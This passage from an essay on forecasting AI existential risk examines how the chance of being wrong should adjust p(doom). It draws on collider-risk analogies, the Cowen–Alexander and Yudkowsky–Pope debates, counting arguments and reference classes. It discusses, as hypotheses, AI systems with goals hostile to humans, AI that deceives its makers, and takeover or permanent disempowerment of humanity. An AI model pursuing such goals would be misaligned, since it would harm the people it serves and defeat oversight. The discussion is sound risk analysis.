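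Harms thinks anyone who gives doom less than a 5% chance if superintelligence arrives is overconfident or uninformed, and he suggests that the reviewer may be more extreme than the authors. Measured in bits from even odds, however, the reviewer's 2.6% is less extreme than Yudkowsky's supposed 99% (5.2 bits against 6.6). The reviewer also gave about 8% to catastrophe by other routes, such as people misusing AI. Harms says the cause shouldn't matter, and counting every route brings the reviewer's total to roughly 10%, or 3.1 bits.

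The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised broader doubts about estimates such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He worried that people who fear AI have put far more effort into finding arguments for the danger than anyone has into finding arguments against it. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts, because a word like "agent" may fit AI systems well enough for each step but not for the conclusion. A ten-step chain can support 99% confidence in its conclusion only if each step is about 99.9% certain.

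One defender of high estimates replied that the imbalance matters less now because people have been searching for arguments for so long. By the thousandth argument, he said, even ten times as much effort on one side makes little difference. He thought social pressure in the wider world distorted judgment more, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. Both biases seem real, and they push in opposite directions, so pointing out just one can't show that an estimate is too high or too low.

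Harms defends the authors' confidence more directly, saying they became so pessimistic after years of looking for solutions and finding none. How strongly this supports their pessimism depends on how likely they were to find a solution if one existed. Suppose there is an even chance that people can solve alignment in time, and that the search had an 80% chance of finding a solution if there was one. Its failure then raises the probability that there is no solution from 50% to 83%. To raise it to 99%, the search would need to have been 99% likely to succeed if a solution existed, which is a lot to expect of a small group working mostly before powerful AI systems existed.

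Long study can also increase confidence faster than accuracy. Plous describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case study in four parts and asked them the same questions about the patient after each part. After the first part, they answered 26% of the questions correctly and were 33% confident on average. Their confidence grew with each further part, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. AI researchers can learn from experiments, whereas Oskamp's participants could only read a case study. Still, to persuade outsiders, they would need to point to predictions that their years of work helped them get right.

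## How does the chance that one's model is wrong change the estimate?

A p(doom) of 99% that comes straight from a person's reasoning doesn't account for the chance that the reasoning is wrong. To correct it, they have to estimate that chance and what their p(doom) would be if the reasoning were wrong.

Let m be the model's answer, e the chance that the model is wrong, and f the *fallback probability*, which is the probability of doom the person would hold on learning that the model was wrong. Doom can happen with the model right or with the model wrong, and the law of total probability adds the two cases:

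p = (1 − e)m + ef

The same formula can be written as p = m + e(f − m), so the correction moves the estimate from m towards f by a fraction e of the distance between them. It raises the estimate if f is above m and lowers it if f is below.

| Model's answer (m) | Chance it is wrong (e) | Fallback (f) | Corrected p(doom) | Survival credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 50% | 94.1% | 5.9% |
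| 99% | 10% | 5% | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 99% | 10% | 95% | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 23% | 77% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 98.9% |

In the first row, a 10% chance of error lowers p(doom) by only about five percentage points, but it raises the credence in survival from 1% to 5.9%, nearly six times as high. In the last row, an increase of one percentage point makes p(doom) eleven times as high. The same amount of doubt hardly changes the estimate of someone whose model gives 20%.

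### What an extreme overall estimate requires

The formula limits how extreme an overall estimate can be. Humanity's chance of survival is at least e(1 − f), the chance that the model is wrong and humanity survives. If a person puts e at 10% and has an overall p(doom) of 99%, then 10% × (1 − f) can be at most 1%, so f must be at least 90% even if their model makes doom certain. If the model gives 99%, f must also be 99%.

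Such a person has to believe that doom would still be at least 90% likely even if their reasons for expecting it were mistaken. Some pessimists believe this because they think most surprises about AI would be bad.

Very low estimates have a similar limit, because p(doom) is at least ef. The next table applies both limits to some of the estimates already discussed, treating each as an overall probability.

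| Overall p(doom) | Fallback needed if e is 10% | Fallback needed if e is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% (Yampolskiy) | at least 99.9% | at least 99% |
| 99% | at least 90% | any |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | at most 3.8% | at most 38% |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | at most 0.0002% | at most 0.002% |

The superforecasters' median is fairly easy to defend by this standard. Someone can hold it while admitting a one in ten chance of being badly wrong about AI, as long as their estimate in that case would be something like the AI experts' 3%. Thorstad's figure is much harder to defend. Even if the estimate to fall back on is only 1%, the chance that the reasoning behind Thorstad's figure is wrong can be no more than 1 in 50,000.

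### The collider argument

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out this correction for disasters that scientists consider almost impossible. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

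Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Ord and his co-authors reply that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, practically any estimate we would fall back on if its argument were wrong will be higher. They add that, by the same reasoning, doubt should lower extremely high estimates.

Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could make "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. One influential analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the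 estimated risk.

That comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the argument can be wrong without a disaster happening. If the chance of disaster given a mistake were one in a million, the possibility of a mistake would add only about three in a billion to the risk.

A flaw did turn up in the safety case. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe because natural cosmic rays produce similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were, so the Earth's survival alone could not show that the collisions were safe. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which supported the physicists' conclusion.

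For the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, then e × f has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming this without a further argument would be overly bold. A physicist could answer that most ways of being wrong about black holes don't involve one destroying the Earth. With f at one in a million, the expected deaths would be less than one. The dispute is therefore mainly about f, which can't be estimated from data on how often scientists make mistakes.

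Correcting for model error can change an estimate enormously without changing what anyone should do. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an official analysis of the black-hole risk, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one in a billion chance that his reasoning was wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster in that case, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸. That is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰ but still far too small to worry about.

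Scott Alexander applied the same idea to everyday forecasts in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. The chance that a programmer made a serious mistake, or that someone switched the candidates' names, is far greater than one in a billion. If that chance is 1%, and you would call the race even without the model, your probability should be about 99.5%. Alexander calls the model's figure the internal confidence level and yours the external one.

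If you are 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can lower your probability of catastrophe by a factor of about a hundred at most, even if the argument implies a probability of one in 10²⁰.

Alexander points out that lottery odds need no such correction. The lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for one ticket holder than for another, so the fallback estimate is the same as the model's.

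### How likely is the model to be wrong?

Ord and his co-authors collected evidence on how often scientific work goes wrong:

- Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers. One statistical model suggested that the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.
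- Hospital staff get drug doses wrong roughly 1% to 2% of the time, although they know that lives are at stake.

These rates are probably a lower bound for forecasts of AI catastrophe. They mostly cover mistakes that other people can detect, in fields with settled methods. Serious forecasts also fail because the model leaves something out. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Sometimes the background theory is inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactive decay produces heat.

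Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

1 − e = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

Someone forecasting AI catastrophe might be 80% sure of their theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals. Given that theory, they might be 75% sure of their account of how companies and governments will behave, and 99% sure of their arithmetic. The product is about 59%, so e, the chance that their model is wrong, is about 41%. If their model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe and their fallback estimate is 50%, their overall p(doom) should be about 79%. These numbers are invented, but it's hard to see how anyone could be much surer about how governments will behave.

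"Wrong" also has to mean the same thing in e and in f. In mathematics, bad arguments often have true conclusions. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* repeats a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she could repair all but one of them without major changes to the theorems. Someone who sets e at 50% because half of all proofs contain errors must also accept, when setting f, that a theorem is probably true even if its proof fails. The essay contrasts this with psychology, where better methods often shrink or reverse a flawed study's result.

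A forecasting model with a long record can provide better evidence. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, found that events that standard models of US congressional elections predict once in 10,000 elections happen almost every year. The models assume that surprises follow a normal distribution, so they give huge upsets almost no chance. In Texas in 2006, for example, the House majority leader, Tom DeLay, resigned after an indictment, too late for his party to replace him on the ballot, and his safe Republican district elected a Democrat.

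Even a long record doesn't reveal e and f separately. Suppose a model gives certain events a probability of 1 in 10,000, but they happen 1% of the time. The model could be wrong 10% of the time, with the events having a 10% chance when it is, or wrong 2% of the time, with the events having a 50% chance. The difference doesn't matter for forecasting more events of the same kind. But models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so forecasters have to judge both numbers.

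Ebanks and his co-authors dealt with the problem by changing the model to allow for national swings and larger local surprises. The new model's probabilities matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred across 14,710 district elections. When someone can say what their model leaves out, adding it to the model is better than making a vague allowance for error.

An estimate should account for possible errors in a model's structure as well as uncertainty about its inputs. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, after allowing the probabilities of the individual steps to vary over several orders of magnitude, but this assumes the list of steps is right. If there were a 10% chance that the list is wrong, and the risk of catastrophe in that case were 10%, the overall estimate would be 2.4%. If the risk in that case were 50%, the estimate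 would be 6.4%.

### Does the doubt itself need correcting?

Anyone who estimates e could be wrong about that too, and about how wrong they might be. In 1739 David Hume argued that a person who followed reason alone would have to keep adding such doubts until nothing remained of the original belief. If each new doubt reduces a belief to 90% of its previous strength, the belief falls below 10% of its original strength after 22 rounds.

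Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020) argue in *Till at last there remain nothing* that the usual mathematical versions of Hume's argument leave out half of the formula, the part for the chance that a claim is true even if the judgment supporting it is wrong. In their example, a claim has a 90% chance of being true if the judgment one level up is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong, and the same holds at every level. As levels of doubt are added, the probability falls from 90% to 86% to 84.4% and settles at 83.3%. Each new doubt has less effect than the one before. With other numbers, further doubts can raise the probability. If the two chances are 80% and 30%, and the person starts out undecided at the highest level, it rises from 55% towards 60%.

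For p(doom), the regress is simpler to stop, because the formula uses only the average value of e, the chance that the model is wrong, as long as the fallback is the same whichever value is right. Suppose someone puts e at 10% but thinks there is a 20% chance that the real figure is 30%. Their average is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%, so they should use 14% from the start and make one correction. If the model gives 99% and the fallback is 50%, p(doom) is then 92.1% instead of 94.1%.

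Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, denies that reason requires repeated rounds of doubt about one's own reliability. Suppose you will lose $1,000 if you solve a quadratic equation incorrectly. If you have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to you. To doubt that estimate in turn, you would need new information, such as a record of how accurate your past estimates of your own reliability were. An AI risk forecaster who has repeatedly been too sure of their own models has such information and should raise e.

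Ord and his co-authors considered the possibility that their own paper is wrong. They supposed a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value. The report's estimate of one in a billion would then become about one in 10 million, which is a tenth of their corrected figure but still a hundred times the original.

### Has the number already been corrected?

A p(doom) of 90% may already account for the doubt that people often give as a reason to lower it, which is that nobody can predict a new technology that well. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, thinks that people with high estimates have usually taken model error into account, and sketches how one of them might reason. Nearly every future they can imagine in detail ends in extinction, so their model gives 99%. They then allow about 10% for welcome surprises, such as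 regulation that delays powerful AI by a decade or unexpectedly fast progress in safety research, which brings their overall estimate to 90%.

The forecaster in this sketch also says that their model is "almost certainly wrong". This is compatible with such a high number because they expect most errors to leave humanity no better off. Their view can be described consistently in two ways, both of which give 90%. If "wrong" covers every error, e might be 95% and f about 89.5%. If it covers only errors that would save humanity, e is about 9% and f is zero. A critic who combines the 95% from the first description with the zero from the second gets 5%, which doesn't follow from either description.

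Repeating a correction does similar damage. Suppose a forecaster starts with 99%, applies an e of 10% and a fallback f of 5%, and reports "about 90%". A listener who applies the same correction again gets 81%, and a third person who corrects that number gets 74%. The credence in survival has risen from 10% to 26% although nobody has learned anything. With enough repetitions, the estimate would approach the fallback.

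A single forecaster can also count the same surprise twice. If their model already includes a 5% chance of an international ban on dangerous AI, the ban shouldn't also count towards e. Langosco recommends putting most doubts into the model, because a specific doubt can raise or lower the estimate, while a general feeling of uncertainty doesn't point in any direction. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* likewise rejects the inference from "we can't predict this" to "it will be fine".

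Langosco offers no survey to support the claim about what people usually include, and published estimates rarely show whether it is true. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantified existential hazards and found that all those covering AI relied on subjective opinion. Few people who gave subjective estimates said how uncertain they were.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* proposes stating two numbers, a credence "by my lights" and a credence "all things considered". Someone might say that their own view of the evidence gives 80%, but that they hold 60% after allowing for the views of people they respect. According to the essay, the first number is usually more useful to others, who can then make their own allowance, but the person should use the second to make decisions. A reader who has only the corrected estimate p can recover the model's answer, m = (p − ef)/(1 − e), if they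 know the chance e that the model is wrong and the estimate f that applies if it is. For example, if p is 94.1%, e is 10% and f is 50%, then m is 99%.

### Asking for the three numbers

A survey could collect all of these separately. After fixing the event and the deadline, it could ask:

1. What is your overall probability that this happens, taking everything into account?
2. What are your main reasons for that answer? If they are correct, what is the probability?
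3. How likely is it that those reasons are mistaken in a way that would make you abandon your answer to question 2?
4. Suppose you learned that they were mistaken in that way, but not what the mistake was. What probability would you give then?

The second question gives m, the third e and the fourth f. The fourth leaves out the nature of the mistake because respondents who can choose one will probably choose whichever comes to mind most easily, which could be unusually hopeful or frightening. Asking for the overall probability first keeps respondents from calculating it from their other answers.

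Suppose someone estimates the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.4% overall. They also put it at 0.4% if their reasons are correct and 5% if they are mistaken, and they see a 20% chance that they are mistaken. The last three answers imply an overall probability of 1.3%, about three times the one they gave. They might decide that 5% was too high, or that their overall estimate had never allowed for being wrong. An interviewer should show them the discrepancy and let them choose which answer to change.

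## If the model is wrong, is survival more likely or less?

Two people can agree that their models of AI may be wrong and still disagree about whether that makes catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose each has a model that gives a 60% chance of doom, and each sees a 25% chance that the model is wrong. If one would fall back on a 5% chance of doom in that case, their overall p(doom) is about 46%. If the other would fall back on 90%, theirs is about 68%. People have argued for fallback probabilities at least that far apart, usually without using that term.

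### Does ignorance favor survival?

The economist Tyler Cowen gave the best-known argument for a low fallback in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, and calls existential risk from AI a "distant possibility" like every other future. He acknowledges that the printing press helped bring about the Wars of Religion and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still want it.

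Cowen also distrusts long arguments about the future. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it's easier to describe how everything might end than how a transformed society would hold together. People who keep arguing about AI will therefore tend to become pessimistic whether or not the danger is real. Suppose years of thinking about AI would leave a person pessimistic in 90% of worlds headed for doom and 80% of worlds headed for survival. Learning of that person's pessimism should then multiply a listener's odds of doom by only 1.125, which would raise a 10% probability to 11%.

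In the 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, those who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates, which fits this account. But the same pattern would also appear if the danger is real and takes time to understand. And someone who discards a biased argument only returns to what they believed before hearing it, which may not have been optimistic.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the name *safe uncertainty fallacy* to the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, nobody could say what it would do, but hardly anyone would conclude that it was safe.

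One premise Alexander considers in support of Cowen's conclusion is that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. In his example, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who want uranium, or they might have died long ago. Someone who lists 100 possibilities, including "they kill everyone", could put the danger at 1%, and at 0.5% after thinking of another 100. But the possibilities aren't equally likely or equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than "the aliens' religion requires them to give us gingerbread cookies every 555 years".

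Extinction also covers many scenarios. If there are 50 mutually exclusive ways for AI to cause it, each with a 0.5% chance, the total probability is 25%. A person can be agnostic in Cowen's sense about each one and still have a high p(doom).

Another candidate is that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

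Alexander put extinction from AI at 33% and thought humanity would probably be fine, so his criticism doesn't depend on expecting doom. He objects that "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%, and that Cowen would have to defend whichever he meant. The best defense for a low number is probably that people have invented many things and are still here. This argument from past cases has to be weighed against arguments from other past cases. It also works better for social effects than for technical failures. An engineer in 1950 could have known that a particular reactor was likely to melt down without being able to predict how nuclear power would change politics.

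### Does ignorance favor doom?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks mistakes mostly make things worse. On the Bankless podcast in 2023, he said he was certainly wrong about something, and compared the situation to building a rocket for the first time. It would be no surprise if the builder had made a mistake, but very surprising if the mistake made the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel". A working rocket needs many parts to fit together closely, so a random change to the design is much more likely to ruin than improve it.

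In an April 2022 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if humanity survived, it would be because the pessimists' model was wrong in a way that happened to help. He thought such surprises happen, though rarely to people attempting something very difficult, and he warned against planning around any particular one. He therefore doesn't treat catastrophe as certain. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, explains that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty either. They mean it as a person might shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a doctor could conceivably invent a cure in time.

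The alignment researcher Quentin Pope, who put doom at around 5%, responded to the rocket comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He says the remark might be about optimists, in which case he agrees with it, because someone who expects alignment to be easy should become more worried on learning that they are wrong. But if Yudkowsky was talking about himself, Pope thinks he made a serious mistake. On that reading, Yudkowsky is like an outside commentator who gives reasons why the engineer's rocket is doomed, and if those reasons turn out to be wrong, the rocket's chances improve.

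Pope could imagine Yudkowsky's remark making sense only if Yudkowsky had started by giving humanity a one in a million chance of survival, before considering any specific evidence, and had then found evidence that raised it to one in 10,000. Learning that he had misread that evidence would then make him more pessimistic. Nothing else Yudkowsky says suggests that he reasoned this way.

If "wrong" means that a person's arguments carry no weight at all, Pope's point implies that the fallback is whatever probability they held before they accepted those arguments. If someone was at 30% and the case for danger took them to 95%, their fallback is 30%. It could be above 95% only if they had started above 95%.

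Errors about how AI systems learn can also make survival seem either more or less likely than it is. Yudkowsky once guessed that generative adversarial networks, a method for teaching AI to produce images, could not have worked on the first try, and he used this as a sign of how easily work in the field fails. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within a day. That is slight evidence that new methods in machine learning fail less often than Yudkowsky assumed.

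Pope also doubts that machine learning is much like rocketry. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or double its size without changing anything else, and it will usually still work. A rocket with twice the fuel would probably explode. These examples weaken the idea that every mistake is fatal, but they mostly show that a network stays *capable* when people alter it. If its goals were slightly wrong, the same robustness could make it more dangerous, because the mistake wouldn't cause a noticeable failure.

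Pope also corrects a common argument from evolution. Pessimists often say that evolution "trained" humans to eat nutritious food but we ended up wanting ice cream, so AI systems will also end up with goals their makers never intended. Pope replies that evolution shaped how people learn, and each person then learns their own tastes. Someone who eats ice cream finds it rewarding and wants more, which makes them a new learner with a new diet rather than an old learner behaving strangely after training. If Pope is right, the example gives little reason to expect a trained AI system to behave differently once it is in use. It also gives no reason to expect the system to be safe, so a pessimist who relied on the example should return to the estimate they held before considering it.

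### Counting the possible outcomes

A pessimist might defend a high starting probability of catastrophe by arguing that good outcomes are a small share of the possible ones. Most arrangements of the Earth's atoms contain no living humans, and most goals an AI system could have don't include keeping humans alive. On this argument, we should expect a bad outcome unless we have a specific reason to expect a good one.

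The version about atoms is easy to answer. The great majority of possible arrangements of atoms were just as lifeless in past years, yet people are still here, because the world changes from one arrangement to a similar one, not to a random one.

The version about goals is more serious. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces it through years of Yudkowsky's writing, including a remark that a million bits could describe 2 to the power of a million possible minds. Gyges compares the argument to the creationist claim that a working protein is as unlikely as a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than assembling them from scratch, which is why the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and huge amounts of human writing, so they can reach only a tiny and unusual part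 of the space of possible minds. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still create a disastrous one.

The result of a count also depends on the method of counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

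- If we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the edge, the answer is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, and nothing in the question favors one method over another. The phrase "a random goal" is at least as vague as "a random line".

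*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) tests this kind of reasoning on a case where the answer is known. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that give the right answers on those 992 pairs has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions give nonsense on the remaining pairs. A counting argument therefore implies that the network will almost certainly fail on new sums, but networks do learn to add. Networks that fail on new data are not hard to find, since researchers in another experiment deliberately produced some that scored almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but ended at a network that got 98.5% of the new cases right.

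This is a strong objection to using counts as probabilities. One answer is that engineers saw networks memorize their training data and spent years finding methods that avoid it, whereas with a superintelligence they may get only one try. Belrose and Pope also go further than their evidence when they conclude that, without counting arguments, there is very little reason left to worry about AI systems that deceive their makers. Rejecting a bad argument for danger leaves a person uncertain until they have some other reason to feel safe.

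A commenter on the Bertrand essay argued that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any sensible method of counting. The essay's author replied that legs are also rare among the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces the goal "don't kill people" as reliably.

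The commenter's own guesses depend heavily on training, which the count leaves out. They began with an astronomically small chance that a random superintelligence would be friendly, but thought that training on human text might raise it to around 20%, and further training to 50%. A person who discovers that their theory of AI training is wrong still knows that developers use human text and test their systems, so their fallback estimate should take this into account rather than use the figure for a mind picked at random.

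### Situations that go wrong by default

Langosco argues that people who seem to disagree about uncertainty often disagree about what kind of situation humanity is in. In a *default-success* situation, things go well unless several things go wrong together. For example, an airliner can usually survive bad weather, a radio failure or a skipped checklist, but it may crash if all three happen at once. In a *default-failure* situation, things go badly unless nearly everything goes right. A new computer program usually crashes the first time someone runs it, and after the programmer fixes one bug, another can crash it again.

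Discovering an error has very different effects in the two situations. Suppose a program has five suspicious lines, each with an independent 50% chance of containing a fatal bug. The program has a 96.9% chance of crashing. If the programmer learns that one of the lines is fine, that chance falls only to 93.8%. A pessimist who sees AI this way can admit being wrong about one danger, or even two, and barely change their estimate. But this relies on the dangers being independent. If all five suspicions came from the same misunderstanding of the programming language, clearing it up would remove them all.

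Langosco says tasks fail by default when people are attempting them for the first time or when a competent adversary is trying to break the system. Building a superintelligence could meet both conditions. Langosco compares a worried safety researcher to a company's head of computer security who believes the company's system is insecure. Telling the head of security "You don't completely understand the system, so you might be wrong" would be no comfort. People who gave a 90% chance in February 2020 that COVID would be a disaster were right, although they got many details wrong.

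Langosco had heard the objection "you're too uncertain for that" both from people who wanted to lower 90% to 10% and from people who wanted to lower 10% to 0.5%, so general uncertainty doesn't determine how far to lower an estimate.

Critics in the comments replied that "default-failure" is the model in dispute. One couldn't see how to reach default-failure without assuming that an accident would produce a superintelligence with a more or less random, unfriendly goal. Langosco agreed that AI looks like a default-failure situation only to someone who already has reasons to think so, and said the post wasn't meant to provide those reasons. The same critic said the real question was whether historical accidents tell us much about existential catastrophes, and gave little weight to how hard people had thought about the matter unless they had a record of being right about similar things.

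Another critic compared superintelligence to a huge bomb made from a chemical that nobody has made yet. People who doubt the danger doubt that anyone can make the chemical, or that it will react. They aren't claiming that the bomb will be easy to defuse. Similarly, people who doubt the danger from AI question whether such a system can be built, whether it would pursue its own goals, and whether it would be hard to align. In 2023, commenters could also say that existing systems didn't plan or act in the world. That objection is weaker now that AI systems routinely carry out long tasks as agents, although carrying out an assigned task is different from having a goal that conflicts with what users want.

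The critics are right that the head of security analogy assumes too much, because a head of security already knows that the system exists and that attackers want to get in. A closer comparison would be someone who believes that the company will one day have a new kind of system that will attack the company itself. It would be reasonable to tell that person they might be wrong.

### Errors in a plan and errors in a warning

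Yudkowsky's rocket and Pope's commentator both make sense because they involve different kinds of mistake. A false assumption in a plan for making AI safe will usually make the plan work less well, whereas a false assumption in an argument for expecting disaster usually means disaster is less likely.

Langosco gives an example of each, though not for this purpose. Nobody knows what the first AI system to surpass humans at scientific research will be good or bad at, which is a reason for pessimism because any safety plan that depends on guessing correctly may fail. Langosco also expects that no international ban will delay powerful AI by more than ten years, but isn't sure. This is a reason for optimism, since a longer delay would give researchers more time.

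A fallback probability is the probability of catastrophe a person would assign if their reasons for their own estimate were wrong. A pessimist's reasons are mostly arguments that AI is dangerous, so their fallback will usually be lower than the estimate from their model. Errors in safety plans matter less than one might expect, because most pessimists already assume that the plans will fail.

If a person's model gives a 99% chance of doom, an error in the model can raise that by at most one point but can lower it by dozens. Suppose one error in 20 would bring the risk down to 50%. Then the fallback, meaning the probability of doom if the model is wrong, can't be higher than 97.5% (0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 50%), even if all the other errors make doom certain. To keep a fallback of 99%, a person has to believe that hardly any of their possible mistakes would lower the risk substantially. The same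 limit applies to optimists near 0%, for whom nearly every mistake that matters would raise the risk.

An error in a pessimist's model doesn't always mean a much better outcome. For example, a pessimist may wrongly expect AI systems to develop strange goals, when in fact they will obey whoever controls them. A small group may then use them to take power permanently, and humanity might do only slightly better than the pessimist predicted.

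### Ten ways of being wrong

The easiest way to estimate a fallback is to list the possible errors and ask what each would imply. Two invented people, Dora and Emil, serve as examples. Dora's model gives a 95% chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity by 2100, and Emil's gives 2%. The first column of numbers in each table shows how likely each error is, assuming the person is wrong. The second shows the p(doom) they would hold after learning they had made that error.

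| How Dora could be wrong | Share of her possible errors | p(doom) in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence by 2100 | 20% | 3% |
| It exists but couldn't overpower humanity | 10% | 5% |
| It has no goals that conflict with ours | 25% | 15% |
| Ordinary methods are enough to align it | 30% | 20% |
| It comes sooner than she thought, from a less careful developer | 15% | 98% |
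| **Fallback (weighted average)** | | **26%** |

Dora's first four rows roughly follow *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, which calls the people who hold such views "Fizzlers", "How-skeptics", "Why-skeptics" and "Solvabilists". Her p(doom) is above zero in all four rows, because people could still misuse AI or a single developer could be reckless.

Emil's first three rows contradict Pope's premises that today's alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, that progress will be fairly smooth, and that training on human data makes AI minds more like human ones.

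| How Emil could be wrong | Share of his possible errors | p(doom) in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Today's alignment methods fail on more capable systems | 30% | 45% |
| AI becomes far more capable in a sudden jump | 20% | 35% |
| Training on human data doesn't produce humanlike goals | 20% | 40% |
| Competition leads developers to release systems they know are unsafe | 20% | 30% |
| AI stalls well short of superintelligence | 10% | 0.5% |
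| **Fallback (weighted average)** | | **35%** |

Emil's fallback is higher than Dora's, even though his model gives a far lower number. These estimates are consistent, because he is imagining worlds in which his reasons for calm have failed, while she is mostly imagining worlds in which her reasons for alarm have.

If Dora and Emil each give their own model a 20% chance of being wrong, Dora's overall estimate of doom falls from 95% to 81% and Emil's rises from 2% to 8.5%. Their odds of doom then differ by a factor of about 46, down from about 930.

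Dora's last row supplies more than half of her 26% fallback. Someone who thought, as Yudkowsky does, that most surprises are bad would give that row more weight. If it had 60% of the weight and the other rows kept their relative weights, the fallback would be 64%. That is still well below 95%, so allowing for error would still lower her estimate, to about 89%.

Both lists leave out errors that Dora and Emil can't imagine. Each could add a row for such errors, but would have to choose its probability of doom without a specific mistake to base it on.

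### Choosing a reference class

For errors like these, people often turn to a reference class. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, for example, notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and argues that any estimate should start there. No evidence could change a probability of exactly zero, so people commonly use Laplace's rule of succession to avoid starting at that value. If something has happened in k of n similar cases, the rule puts its probability in the next case at (k + 1)/(n + 2).

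Alexander offers two reference classes with opposite implications. The first is the major inventions since agriculture, about a hundred in all, none of which killed everyone. The second is the dozen or so times that one humanlike species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*. He says the newer species wiped out the older one each time. A commenter on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* thinks no class fits, because no species has ever designed something more intelligent than itself. The commenter uses a probability of about 50% for lack of evidence either way.

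| Reference class | Record | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries that humans have existed | Extinction in 0 of about 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Major inventions | Extinction in 0 of about 100 | 1% |
| No relevant cases | 0 of 0 | 50% |
| More intelligent successor species | Replacement in about 12 of 12 | 93% |

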